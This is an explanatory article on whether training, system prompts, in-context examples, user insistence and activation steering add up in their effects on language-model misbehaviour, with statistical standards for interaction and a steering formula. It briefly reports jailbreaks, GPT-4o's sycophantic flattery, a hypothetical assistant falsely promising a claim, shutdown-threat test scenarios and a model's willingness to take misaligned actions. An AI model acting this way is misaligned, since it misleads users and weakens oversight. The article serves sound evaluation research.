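# Do training, context and user pressure add up in their effects on AI model behaviour?

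## What pressures act on a model's dispositions, and why does their combination matter?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of existing text and writes new text a fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing software or handling email with little supervision. A model's behaviour depends on its training and on the text it is given, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any repeated pressure from the user. Researchers mostly study these influences one at a time, but in ordinary use they occur together. A model that behaves well under each of them separately may not behave well under all of them at once.

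### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition is what a model tends to do, as distinct from a capability, which is what it can do. A disposition is naturally measured as the probability that a behaviour appears in stated conditions. Much of the literature calls it a "propensity". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits as examples, and one of its illustrations shows how a tendency can lead a model to get an answer wrong when it has the ability to get it right. The model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A model may be able to work this out and still take the certain $10 because it leans towards caution, or the 1% chance because it leans towards risk.

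Standard test theory models the chance of success as a curve that only rises with capability, since more capability is never worse. For dispositions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used a hill-shaped curve, where success is likely while the tendency lies within an acceptable band and becomes less likely on either side. The width of the band depends on the task. Their simplest example is a preference for the colour red. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does. The team used prompts to shift such tendencies in both directions in six families of models, measured how far each had moved, and found that estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks.

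The tools for measuring dispositions are still rough. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the approach from four tendencies to 28, including agreeableness, conformity and the need for power. One language model wrote the test questions, each with an intended range of acceptable levels of the tendency, and another model rated that range without seeing the intended answer. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%.

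A model's rate of flattery, for example, also varies with the kind of prompt, so the conditions have to be part of the definition. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a rate for each individual query, its "elicitation probability", which is the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. For many queries that chance is below 1% but not zero. Behaviour that rare barely shows up in a test of a hundred questions, but it matters a great deal in a product that answers millions. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The 99th percentile of these probabilities gives an idea of the worst to expect in 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile does the same for 10,000.

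### The pressures

A pressure is anything applied to a model that changes the probability of a behaviour, for better or worse. The most lasting is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual two stages. The developer first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models, then has it write its own responses, rates them, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. A model fine-tuned on a florist's old letters may end every message with "warmest wishes", even when that is unsuitable, as in a reminder about an unpaid invoice.

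Other pressures work through the model's context, the text it reads before it replies, and leave its weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Examples in the context can change the model's behaviour, an effect that researchers call in-context learning. Each worked example is called a "shot". If three questions with rhyming answers come before a fourth question, the fourth answer will probably rhyme too. Long text can influence the model even when nobody intends it as an example. For instance, fifty pages of a Victorian novel can give a reply about train times a slightly Victorian style. The company that deploys a model usually also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user often never sees. A system prompt can be a single line, such as "Give all distances in kilometres", or many pages long.

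Users also put pressure on models. A jailbreak prompt is text written to get round a model's training or instructions. For example, after a model declines to give spoilers for a detective story, a user might present the request for the ending as a game. Simple insistence can also work, and a model may eventually agree with a user who repeats four times that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Deadlines can have a similar effect. A model told that the figures are due in five minutes may skip a check it would otherwise have made.

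Activation steering is used mainly in research. A running model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. An experimenter with access to these can add another list, called a vector, to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. For example, subtracting the activations for gloomy sentences from those for cheerful ones gives a vector that tends to make replies more cheerful. The prompt stays the same, and the push lasts only while the experimenter keeps adding the vector.

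Some influences on a model don't look like pressures. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied twelve features of a model's situation. These included a threat to replace the model and an instruction to act independently, but also the calendar date and the amount of irrelevant material present.

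Different people control these pressures, but all of them can affect the same disposition. The developer does most of the training, a business customer may fine-tune the model further and writes the system prompt, and the user supplies the conversation. After an episode of excessive flattery in 2025, OpenAI announced changes to both training techniques and system prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that it had largely dealt with some behaviour problems by updating a system prompt, and was working on them in training for later releases. Such fixes are themselves pressures towards better behaviour, and they act alongside any others on the model.

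### Safety cases and the argument that a model will not

How much this matters depends on what people want to conclude from a test. In several industries, the conclusion takes the form of a safety case. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* uses a Ministry of Defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it later spread to other fields, including car-making and healthcare.

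*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make for a model's safety into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe; control measures such as monitoring would stop it from causing one; it could cause one but reliably will not; or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The third is a propensity argument, which the paper calls "trustworthiness". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds what it calls an alignment safety case around this kind of argument.

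It is easier to argue that a model is unable to do serious harm than to argue that it is safe for other reasons, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability. That argument fails once a model is capable enough to do serious harm, and in 2024 the methods for supporting the alternatives were not well established. Developers already publish judgments about their models' dispositions. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but acknowledged that it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

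Clymer and colleagues describe a propensity argument as having two premises. The first is that evaluators have tested the model reliably in a wide variety of circumstances and found that it behaves as intended. The second is that it will continue to do so for as long as it is in use. The second premise can fail under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use. Two of their examples are pressures in the sense used here. Users collectively may put far more effort into jailbreaks than the evaluators did, and a model's preferences may drift when it runs for much longer than it did in the test. Buhl and colleagues make the absence of drift an explicit claim that the developer must defend, and in their sketch the developer does so by continuing to train the model during deployment. An untested combination of pressures is also a distribution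 shift, even if each pressure appeared somewhere in the tests.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, object to relying so heavily on tests at the point of release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft don't crash. They want evidence from the whole life of a system, including how its developer chose to train it. The objection is fair, but it does not remove the need to know how the finished model responds to several pressures at once.

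### How hard a model must be pushed

Rare misbehaviour is hard to study because it usually doesn't occur during testing. Järviniemi and colleagues built eleven scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by not sending an email it had been ordered to send. They typically saw no misbehaviour in their first versions and had to modify the scenarios to bring it out.

A model that misbehaves in none of 200 independent trials could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as about 1.5% (at the usual 95% level of confidence), which would mean some 15,000 incidents in a million similar conversations. Two models that show no failures without user pressure can also differ in how much pressure they withstand. For example, both might name the right capital of Australia in all 200 trials, but one might give way after three objections from the user and the other only after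 thirty.

Testers increase one pressure until the model shows the unwanted behaviour at a stated rate, such as one reply in ten. The amount of that pressure needed is called the elicitation distance. Its unit depends on the pressure: the size of a steering vector, or the number of worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning examples, or user objections. There is no obvious way to convert one unit into another, such as user objections into fine-tuning examples.

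There is also no obvious point at which a tester should stop pushing. For dangerous capabilities, the aim is to match the effort of a motivated bad actor. Some further improvement is always possible, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, leaves the right amount of effort as an open question. For dispositions, pushing can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a tester who keeps adjusting a scenario in which the model faces a threat of shutdown, until the model misbehaves. The tester then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Inferring an urge for self-preservation from this would be a mistake, because the tester had selected the one version that happened to produce bad behaviour, and almost any change to it would probably lower the rate.

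An elicitation distance is like a bridge's safety margin, the gap between the load the bridge is expected to carry and the load at which it fails. But testers measure an elicitation distance by varying one kind of pressure while holding everything else constant.

### One deployment, several pressures

Suppose a travel insurer builds a customer service assistant by fine-tuning a general-purpose model on transcripts from its best-liked staff, who are warm and accommodating. It adds a forty-page system prompt containing the policy wordings, the house style and an instruction to settle each query in a single conversation. Then a customer whose claim the company has refused spends three hours insisting that the policy covers it, and mentions that a payment is due that evening. The unwanted behaviour here is telling the customer, falsely, that the claim will succeed.

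The developer and the insurer may both have tested conscientiously. The developer tested the original model with stubborn users. The insurer tested the fine-tuned model on short questions and the long system prompt on the original model. The assistant passed each test, but nobody tested the fine-tuned model with the long prompt in a three-hour conversation with a customer.

The insurer is invented, but OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025. The company routinely tests many small training changes independently, then combines them into one updated model. An update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT, combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but the combined model was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed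 the system prompt within days as a stopgap, then restored the earlier version. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the event, without a controlled experiment. It had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time and published no figures for each change alone, so outsiders can't tell whether the effects simply added up or compounded. The changes also came mostly from one source, training, although OpenAI noted that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

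Conversation length is a documented concern. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reported that new training and other updates had improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it didn't give the starting rates. The post also shows that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier messages, which is a problem for any test that presents requests one at a time.

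Two or more pressures can combine in four broad ways. They may add, so that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects on some stated scale (effects that add in plain percentages may not add in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds). They may saturate, so that a further pressure contributes little because the model already misbehaves nearly every time, or because both pressures work by the same route. They may amplify each other, so that pressures that looked harmless in separate tests produce frequent misbehaviour together. Or they may cancel, as they would if a firm rule in the insurer's system prompt offset the customer's insistence. The three successful tests, one by the developer and two by the insurer, are compatible with all four.

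## What would it mean for pressures to add up?

To say that two pressures amplify each other, a researcher first needs to calculate what their combined effect would be if they simply added up. There are several ways to do this, and their results can differ by a factor of ten. The same experiment can therefore count as amplification under one method and interference under another.

### Log-odds and the two-by-two design

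The smallest experiment that can show how two pressures combine has four conditions: neither pressure, the first alone, the second alone, and both. Statisticians call this a two-by-two design. For the travel insurer's assistant, the two pressures might be the forty-page system prompt and the insistent customer. A tester would run many conversations in each condition and record how often the assistant falsely promises that the claim will succeed.

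VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a guide for epidemiologists, define the interaction as the effect of both factors together minus the sum of their separate effects. Written out for any measure m of the behaviour, and simplified, this is:

interaction = m(both) − m(first alone) − m(second alone) + m(neither)

The pressures amplify each other if the result is positive, add if it is zero, and interfere if it is negative. Interference includes both saturation and cancelling. The measure m can be the probability of the behaviour or something calculated from it, and this choice can change the sign of the result.

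The usual alternative to the probability is its log-odds. The odds of a behaviour are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, negative for rarer behaviour and positive for more common behaviour. Adding 3 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 20, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. Starting from log-odds of −6, successive steps of 3 take the probability from 0.25% to 4.7%, 50%, 95.3% and 99.75%. The first and last steps each add about 4.5 percentage points, and the two in the middle each add about 45.

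### One result, several verdicts

A model whose baseline log-odds of misbehaving are −6 misbehaves about 0.25% of the time. If two pressures each add 3 to the log-odds when applied alone, either one raises the rate to 4.7%. If log-odds add, the two together bring the log-odds to −6 + 3 + 3 = 0, a rate of 50%. If probabilities add, each pressure contributes about 4.5 percentage points and the joint rate is only 9.2%.

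Pharmacologists have a third standard, Bliss independence, which treats the two pressures as separate chances of failure. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) explain in *The many dimensions of combination therapy* that two antibiotics are independent in this sense if the share of bacteria that survives both drugs equals the product of the shares that survive each drug alone. A model would likewise behave well only if it withstood both pressures, so its rate of misbehaviour under both would be 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Here that comes to 9.3%, or 9.0% if the calculation counts the small baseline rate only once.

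Epidemiologists often work with ratios instead. Each pressure alone multiplies the baseline rate by about 19, so multiplying by both ratios gives a joint rate of 91%. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) points out that adding log-odds is nearly the same as multiplying rates when outcomes are rare. The two standards give different results here because the joint rate is not small.

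| Standard for "no interaction" | Predicted joint rate | Verdict on an observed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities add | 9.2% | Amplification |
| Independent chances (Bliss) | 9.3% | Amplification |
| Log-odds add | 50% | Interference |
| Rates multiply | 91% | Interference |

If the experiment finds a joint rate of 20%, the interaction is +10.8 percentage points in probability but −1.4 in log-odds, and both calculations are correct.

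The same thing happens in real data. VanderWeele and Knol use a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, and 4.5% for those with both. The combined risk is higher than the 1.5% or so predicted by adding the separate increases in risk, so the exposures appear to amplify each other, but it is lower than the 5.8% predicted by multiplying the relative risks, so they also appear to interfere. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. So if we learn only that two pressures "interact", we learn little more than that both have an effect.

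Disagreements of this kind are common in drug research. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (Asiaee, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared four popular scores on 391,652 experiments, each testing a pair of drugs at a grid of doses. In 21% to 34% of the experiments, depending on which two scores were compared, the drugs were synergistic by one score and antagonistic by the other.

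A poorly chosen standard can also create the appearance of synergy when there is nothing to combine. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) compared how often models satisfied a set of constraints with the rate expected if each constraint were satisfied independently. The models exceeded the expected rate by 26.4 points with one constraint and by 1.1 points with eleven. Because the largest excess occurred with a single constraint, it can't have come from constraints helping each other. The paper calls the apparent synergy a base-rate artifact.

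### The case for log-odds, and its limits

Log-odds suit language models partly because of how the models compute probabilities. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, then converts the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by the total. Adding a fixed amount to one token's score adds the same amount to its log-odds against any other token. In the simplified model that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before this division, so the log-odds between two tokens change in proportion to the strength of the steering. Log-odds are also the scale on which independent evidence adds up in Bayes' theorem. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) started from that theorem in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation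 Steering* to build a model of context and steering, which they fitted to data.

There is direct evidence that small influences within a prompt tend to add up, at least approximately. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) varied harmless details, such as the wording of an irrelevant story, and measured the effect on the answer to an unrelated question with two possible answers. They tested 16 models in 12 settings, with 12,000 random versions of the prompt for each combination of model and setting. They fitted a formula in which every detail adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of one answer. On prompts not used for fitting, the formula typically explained about 75% of the variation, with a range of roughly 30% to 99%.

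Boix-Adsera and Tessler also used the formula to pick details that all pushed in the same direction. With one model and a six-sentence story, rewording alone changed the answer to a moral question from "no" with 94% probability to "yes" with 99.93%. That is a shift of about ten units of log-odds, or fewer than two per sentence. But all of these influences were of one kind, and the answer was a single word or digit. The result makes log-odds a sensible first guess for the scale on which other pressures add, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning and a user's insistence add in the same way.

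Misbehaviour in a long task also differs from the choice of a single token, because pressures that add at each step can seem to amplify each other over the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 100 independent steps, and its log-odds of misbehaving at each step are −9. It misbehaves at least once in 1.2% of tasks. A pressure that adds 3 to the log-odds at every step raises this to 22%, and two such pressures together raise it to 99%. A tester who scored only whole tasks, and added each pressure's effect on the log-odds of misbehaving in a task, would predict 86%. They would therefore report amplification, even though the pressures add exactly at each step.

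The probit scale, which converts a probability into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve, may fit some behaviour as well as log-odds does. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers about one topic and measured how often they gave bad answers about others. On the probit scale, the rates for the trained topic and the other topics fell close to a straight line. The scale could also be used to test whether two pressures add, though the study didn't do this. In the worked example, adding the pressures on the probit scale predicts a joint rate of 30%, so an observed 40% would be amplification on that scale but interference in log-odds.

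A more practical difficulty is that a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose scale has the same problem, add 0.5 to the number of bad responses and 1 to the number of trials. With that correction, a model with no failures in 200 trials has an estimated rate of 0.25%, or log-odds of −6. But its true rate could easily be 0.01%, or as high as 1.5%. If each of two pressures alone produces a rate of 4.7%, adding log-odds predicts a joint rate of 96% if the baseline is 0.01%, but 14% if it is 1.5%. Adding probabilities predicts between 8% and 9.5% for the same baselines. A tester using log-odds could therefore mistake the effect of a poor baseline estimate for an interaction.

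The best argument for using plain probabilities is that they show how many incidents to expect. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. A company likewise needs absolute figures to know how many customers will receive a false promise. VanderWeele and Knol recommend assessing interactions on both additive and multiplicative scales. Asiaee and colleagues use log-odds by default, but they accept that no scale is always correct and suggest reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain.

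### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Whether two changes are equal can depend on the scale used to measure them. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, introduce this problem with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes for one going 60 km/h, so the two changes are equal in speed but not in time. Some conclusions, however, hold on every reasonable scale.

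The psychologist Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, applied this to memory experiments. Psychologists measure the proportion of items people recall in order to draw conclusions about something they can't observe, such as the quality of the stored information. Often they can assume only that recall rises with quality. Many interactions in recall would then disappear or reverse if a different curve linked the two. An interaction is called removable if some rescaling that preserves the order of the results makes the effects add. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like the one linking log-odds to probability, doesn't help unless psychologists also know its exact form.

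Suppose two pressures each raise the rate of misbehaviour on their own. If the joint rate is higher than both separate rates, some rescaling of the rates that preserves their order makes the effects add exactly. The observed joint rate of 20% meets this condition, since each pressure alone gives 4.7%. If the joint rate is lower than one of the separate rates, no such rescaling exists. With a joint rate of 3%, for instance, the second pressure would raise the rate from 0.25% to 4.7% on its own but lower it from 4.7% to 3% when added to the first. For the effects to add, it would have to raise the rescaled rate by the same amount in both cases, and a rescaling that preserves order can't turn a fall into a rise.

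Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example of such a reversal. In a large British study, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it. Among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk of those who had never used it. Reversals are relatively rare, and Berrington de González and Cox warn that counting only reversals as interactions would miss important ones. The gap between 9% and 20% in the worked example is removable, but a company would still face more than twice as many incidents as it had planned for.

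Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 interactions reported in one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as impossible to remove. They also gave 100 psychology students and academics a questionnaire containing a removable interaction, and only four recognised it as removable. Language model researchers face the same problem whenever they report joint effects as differences in percentages.

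Testing each pressure at three strengths gives a more demanding check, even if no reversal appears. Loftus used hypothetical recall rates to illustrate it. Here the same numbers stand for rates of misbehaviour under two pressures:

| | Second pressure: low | Second pressure: medium | Second pressure: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pressure: high** | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **First pressure: medium** | 45% | 50% | 65% |
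| **First pressure: low** | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from bottom to top, so there are no reversals. Even so, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can make these effects add. Suppose that on some such scale each rate is the sum of a contribution from the first pressure (F) and one from the second (S). Because 70% is more than 65%, F(high) + S(medium) must exceed F(medium) + S(high). Because 45% is more than 35%, F(medium) + S(low) must exceed F(low) + S(medium). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling shared terms leaves F(high) + S(low) greater than F(low) + S(high). But the first combination gives 50% and the second 55%, which contradicts this.

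A scale also has to work for more than one pair of pressures. The genetics paper *The geometry of G × E* proves that if effects add on one scale, a rescaling whose curve bends steadily upwards can produce interactions of only one sign. The curve from log-odds to probability bends upwards at probabilities below 50%, so in that range two harmful pressures that add in log-odds will always seem to amplify each other in percentages. If all four rates are below 50% and the joint rate is lower than adding percentages would predict, the pressures interfere on both scales.

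### Ceilings and shared routes

Suppose a model misbehaves half the time and each of two pressures adds 3 to the log-odds of misbehaviour. Either pressure alone raises the rate to 95.3%, and the two together raise it to 99.75%. The second pressure adds 45 percentage points alone but only 4.5 after the first, which is a ceiling effect. On the log-odds scale, it adds 3 in both cases.

Pressures that work by the same route can reach the limit of their combined effect while the rate is still far below 100%. The insurer's training on accommodating staff and a system prompt that emphasises customer satisfaction might both work by making the assistant more agreeable. If the training has already had all the effect this route allows, adding the system prompt might leave the rate at 4.7%. Converting the rates to log-odds would not remove this interaction. If the joint rate were very slightly above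 4.7%, another rescaling could remove it, but only by stretching a tiny range of probabilities for no other reason. If the joint rate were exactly 4.7%, no increasing rescaling would work, but an experimenter would have to establish that the second pressure added nothing to the effect of the first. Wagenmakers and colleagues caution against drawing that conclusion from conditions near 0% or 100%, where real differences are hard to detect.

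Pharmacologists have a separate standard, Loewe additivity, for drugs that share a target. Nyhoegen and colleagues trace it to Siegfried Loewe's work in the 1920s and argue that it complements Bliss independence, which was meant for drugs with different targets. Under Loewe additivity, replacing some of one drug with an equally effective amount of the other doesn't change the result. The idea is easy to apply to elicitation distances. If eight user objections alone bring a model to a 10% rate of misbehaviour, and forty pages of text alone do the same, then four objections with twenty pages should also produce 10%. In general, if A and B are the two elicitation distances, any amounts a and b that satisfy a/A + b/B = 1 should together produce the same rate.

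Loewe's standard is attractive because it never shows an interaction when a drug is combined with itself. Other standards can. Suppose three objections move a model's log-odds from −6 to −5, while six move them to −1. A tester who treated the first three and the last three as separate pressures would expect log-odds of −4, a rate of 1.8%, but would find a rate of 27%. The apparent amplification would come entirely from one pressure whose effect grows faster than its dose. To distinguish this from a real combination of different pressures, the tester would need to measure how the model responds to several amounts of each pressure alone.

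### How averages mislead

Testers usually report a single rate for a whole set of prompts, and that rate can show an interaction between pressures even when no individual prompt has one. Suppose half the prompts have baseline log-odds of −9 and half have −1, and each of two pressures adds exactly 3 to the log-odds on every prompt.

| | Prompts starting at −9 | Prompts starting at −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
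| **Neither pressure** | 0.01% | 27% | 13% |
| **Either pressure alone** | 0.25% | 88% | 44% |
| **Both pressures** | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52% |

If a tester converts the average rates for neither pressure and for each pressure alone into log-odds and adds the effects, the predicted rate under both pressures is 80%, but the measured rate is 52%. The tester would report strong interference, about −1.3 in log-odds, even though the pressures add perfectly on every prompt. This happens because one pressure is enough to bring the rate on the easier half of the prompts close to its ceiling, while both together barely raise the rate on the harder half.

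A treatment can change the log-odds by the same amount in every group but appear to change them by a different amount in the combined population. Medical statisticians call this non-collapsibility. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Campbell and Jansen (2026) give the example of a treatment that lowers the log-odds of lung disease by 0.5 both in smokers, whose baseline risk is 50%, and in non-smokers, whose baseline risk is 12%. In a population that is half smokers, the reduction appears to be only 0.425. Campbell and Jansen expect the distortion to be small in most medical research and largest where baseline risks vary widely. Baselines can vary far more between prompts than between these patients. In the example with prompts at −9 and −1, a pressure that adds 3 to the log-odds on every prompt appears to add 1.6 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second.

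Averages can also create false amplification. Suppose 10% of prompts start at log-odds of +3, where the model already misbehaves nearly every time, and the rest start at −9. If each pressure again adds 3 on every prompt, the average misbehaviour rate is 9.5% with neither pressure, 10.2% with one and 14.3% with both. If we instead added log-odds calculated from the averages, we would predict 10.9% with both.

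Probabilities don't have this problem, since the interaction in the average rate is always the average of the interactions on individual prompts. But that average can hide opposite effects on different prompts. For the prompts split between −9 and −1, the average interaction is −23 percentage points, which combines an amplification of 4 points on the harder half with an interference of 50 points on the easier half. To test whether pressures add in log-odds, a tester has to estimate the rates separately for each prompt, or at least for groups of prompts with similar baselines, and calculate the interaction before averaging. That takes repeated samples of the same prompt under all four conditions.

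## Does activation steering add to the effects of prompts and fine-tuning?

Activation steering is useful for studying combined pressures because an experimenter can set its strength to any number, including a negative one, and apply it on top of any prompt or fine-tuned version of a model. Bigelow and colleagues used it to run the most direct test so far of whether two pressures add. They combined steering with worked examples in the prompt, derived a formula for the joint effect, and checked the formula against thousands of combinations.

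### A formula for steering and examples

In the experiments, the model reads a statement and is asked whether it would say it. One of the two possible replies fits a chosen persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Before the final question, the prompt can contain any number of shots, which are earlier questions, each followed by the reply that fits the persona. The formula gives the log-odds of the persona's reply to the final question.

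In Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of a hypothesis after some evidence are its log-odds beforehand plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis explains the evidence than the alternative does. Here the hypothesis is that the persona is the right one to follow, and the examples are the evidence. If every example were equally informative, N examples would add an amount proportional to N. In practice each example adds less than the one before, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply that amount by N^(−α), which makes the total contribution γN^(1−α). The constant γ reflects how strong the evidence is, and α reflects how quickly the effect of further examples shrinks. If α is 0.5, the contribution grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

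For steering, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that the log-odds of the concept rise linearly as the activations move in that direction. If v is the activations and w is the weights of a linear classifier that reads the persona from them, the log-odds equal w·v plus a constant. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, where d is the steering vector and m is its strength, so the log-odds rise by m(w·d). Since w·d doesn't depend on the prompt, a single number, a, can stand for it.

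Putting the parts together gives:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The term b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The formula has no term that multiplies m by N, which amounts to assuming zero interaction in log-odds. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior probability of the persona, and the examples are evidence for it.

The persona's reply becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens, which Bigelow and colleagues call the crossover point:

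N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the crossover comes at 6 squared, or 36 examples. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds, the examples need to add only the other 3, so the crossover falls to 3 squared, or 9 examples.

| | No examples | 9 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% |
| **Steering worth +3** | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% |

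Here again, effects that add exactly in log-odds would look like a large amplification in percentages. Behaviour also changes quickly near the crossover. With steering, going from 4 examples to 16 raises the rate from 27% to 73%.

The same numbers show a problem with treating elicitation distances as interchangeable. Reaching a 50% rate takes either 36 examples alone or steering worth 6 alone. By Loewe's standard, a tester who uses half the steering should still need half the examples, or 18. The formula requires only 9, because the first few examples have much more effect than later ones. Two pressures that add in log-odds can therefore seem to amplify each other when a tester compares doses.

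### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions. Three covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. They chose personas that the models rarely adopt unprompted but can imitate almost perfectly after enough examples. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and they checked the results on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and persona, they combined 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths. For each count, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random selections of examples.

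This gives 725 averages for each model and persona, and the formula has only four adjustable numbers (a, b, γ and α). To test it, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the results for those left out. The average correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, and 0.97 for Gemma. For crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

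The formula also worked in some less similar settings. The correlation was again 0.98 on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, although this model adopted a persona after only a few examples. It was 0.96 on a task where the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, but 0.87 for personas that models adopt readily, such as one with an interest in science.

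These are strong results, but a high correlation is a weaker test of additivity than it looks. Many of the combinations lie on plateaus where the probability is close to 0 or 1, and any formula that puts the boundary between the plateaus in roughly the right place will correlate well with the data. The crossover results are more informative because they test where the boundary lies at each steering strength. A stricter test would be to add an interaction term to the formula and check whether the predictions improve. The use of averages is another weakness, since Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits averages better than individual results.

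### Where the formula stops working

Steering has a straight-line effect only within limits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit was a strength of about 3 in either direction for the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questions, but only 1.5 for the other two sets. At much larger strengths, the probability of the persona's reply drifted towards 50%, even when the prompt contained very many examples. Those examples alone bring the probability close to 100%, so strong steering towards the persona reverses its usual effect and lowers the probability, probably because the model has stopped giving meaningful answers.

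Theory supports the same conclusion. In the simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, very strong steering makes the output practically independent of the prompt, so any pressure applied through the prompt would add almost nothing.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied steering strength over a wide range in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite, and separately estimated whether the model could still answer coherently. The log-odds of the trait rose linearly at first, then curved and levelled off. Coherence was best with little or no steering and declined as the strength grew. Because the effect on the trait saturates even on the log-odds scale, two influences that act through the same activations might add when both are small but have less than their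 summed effect when both are large.

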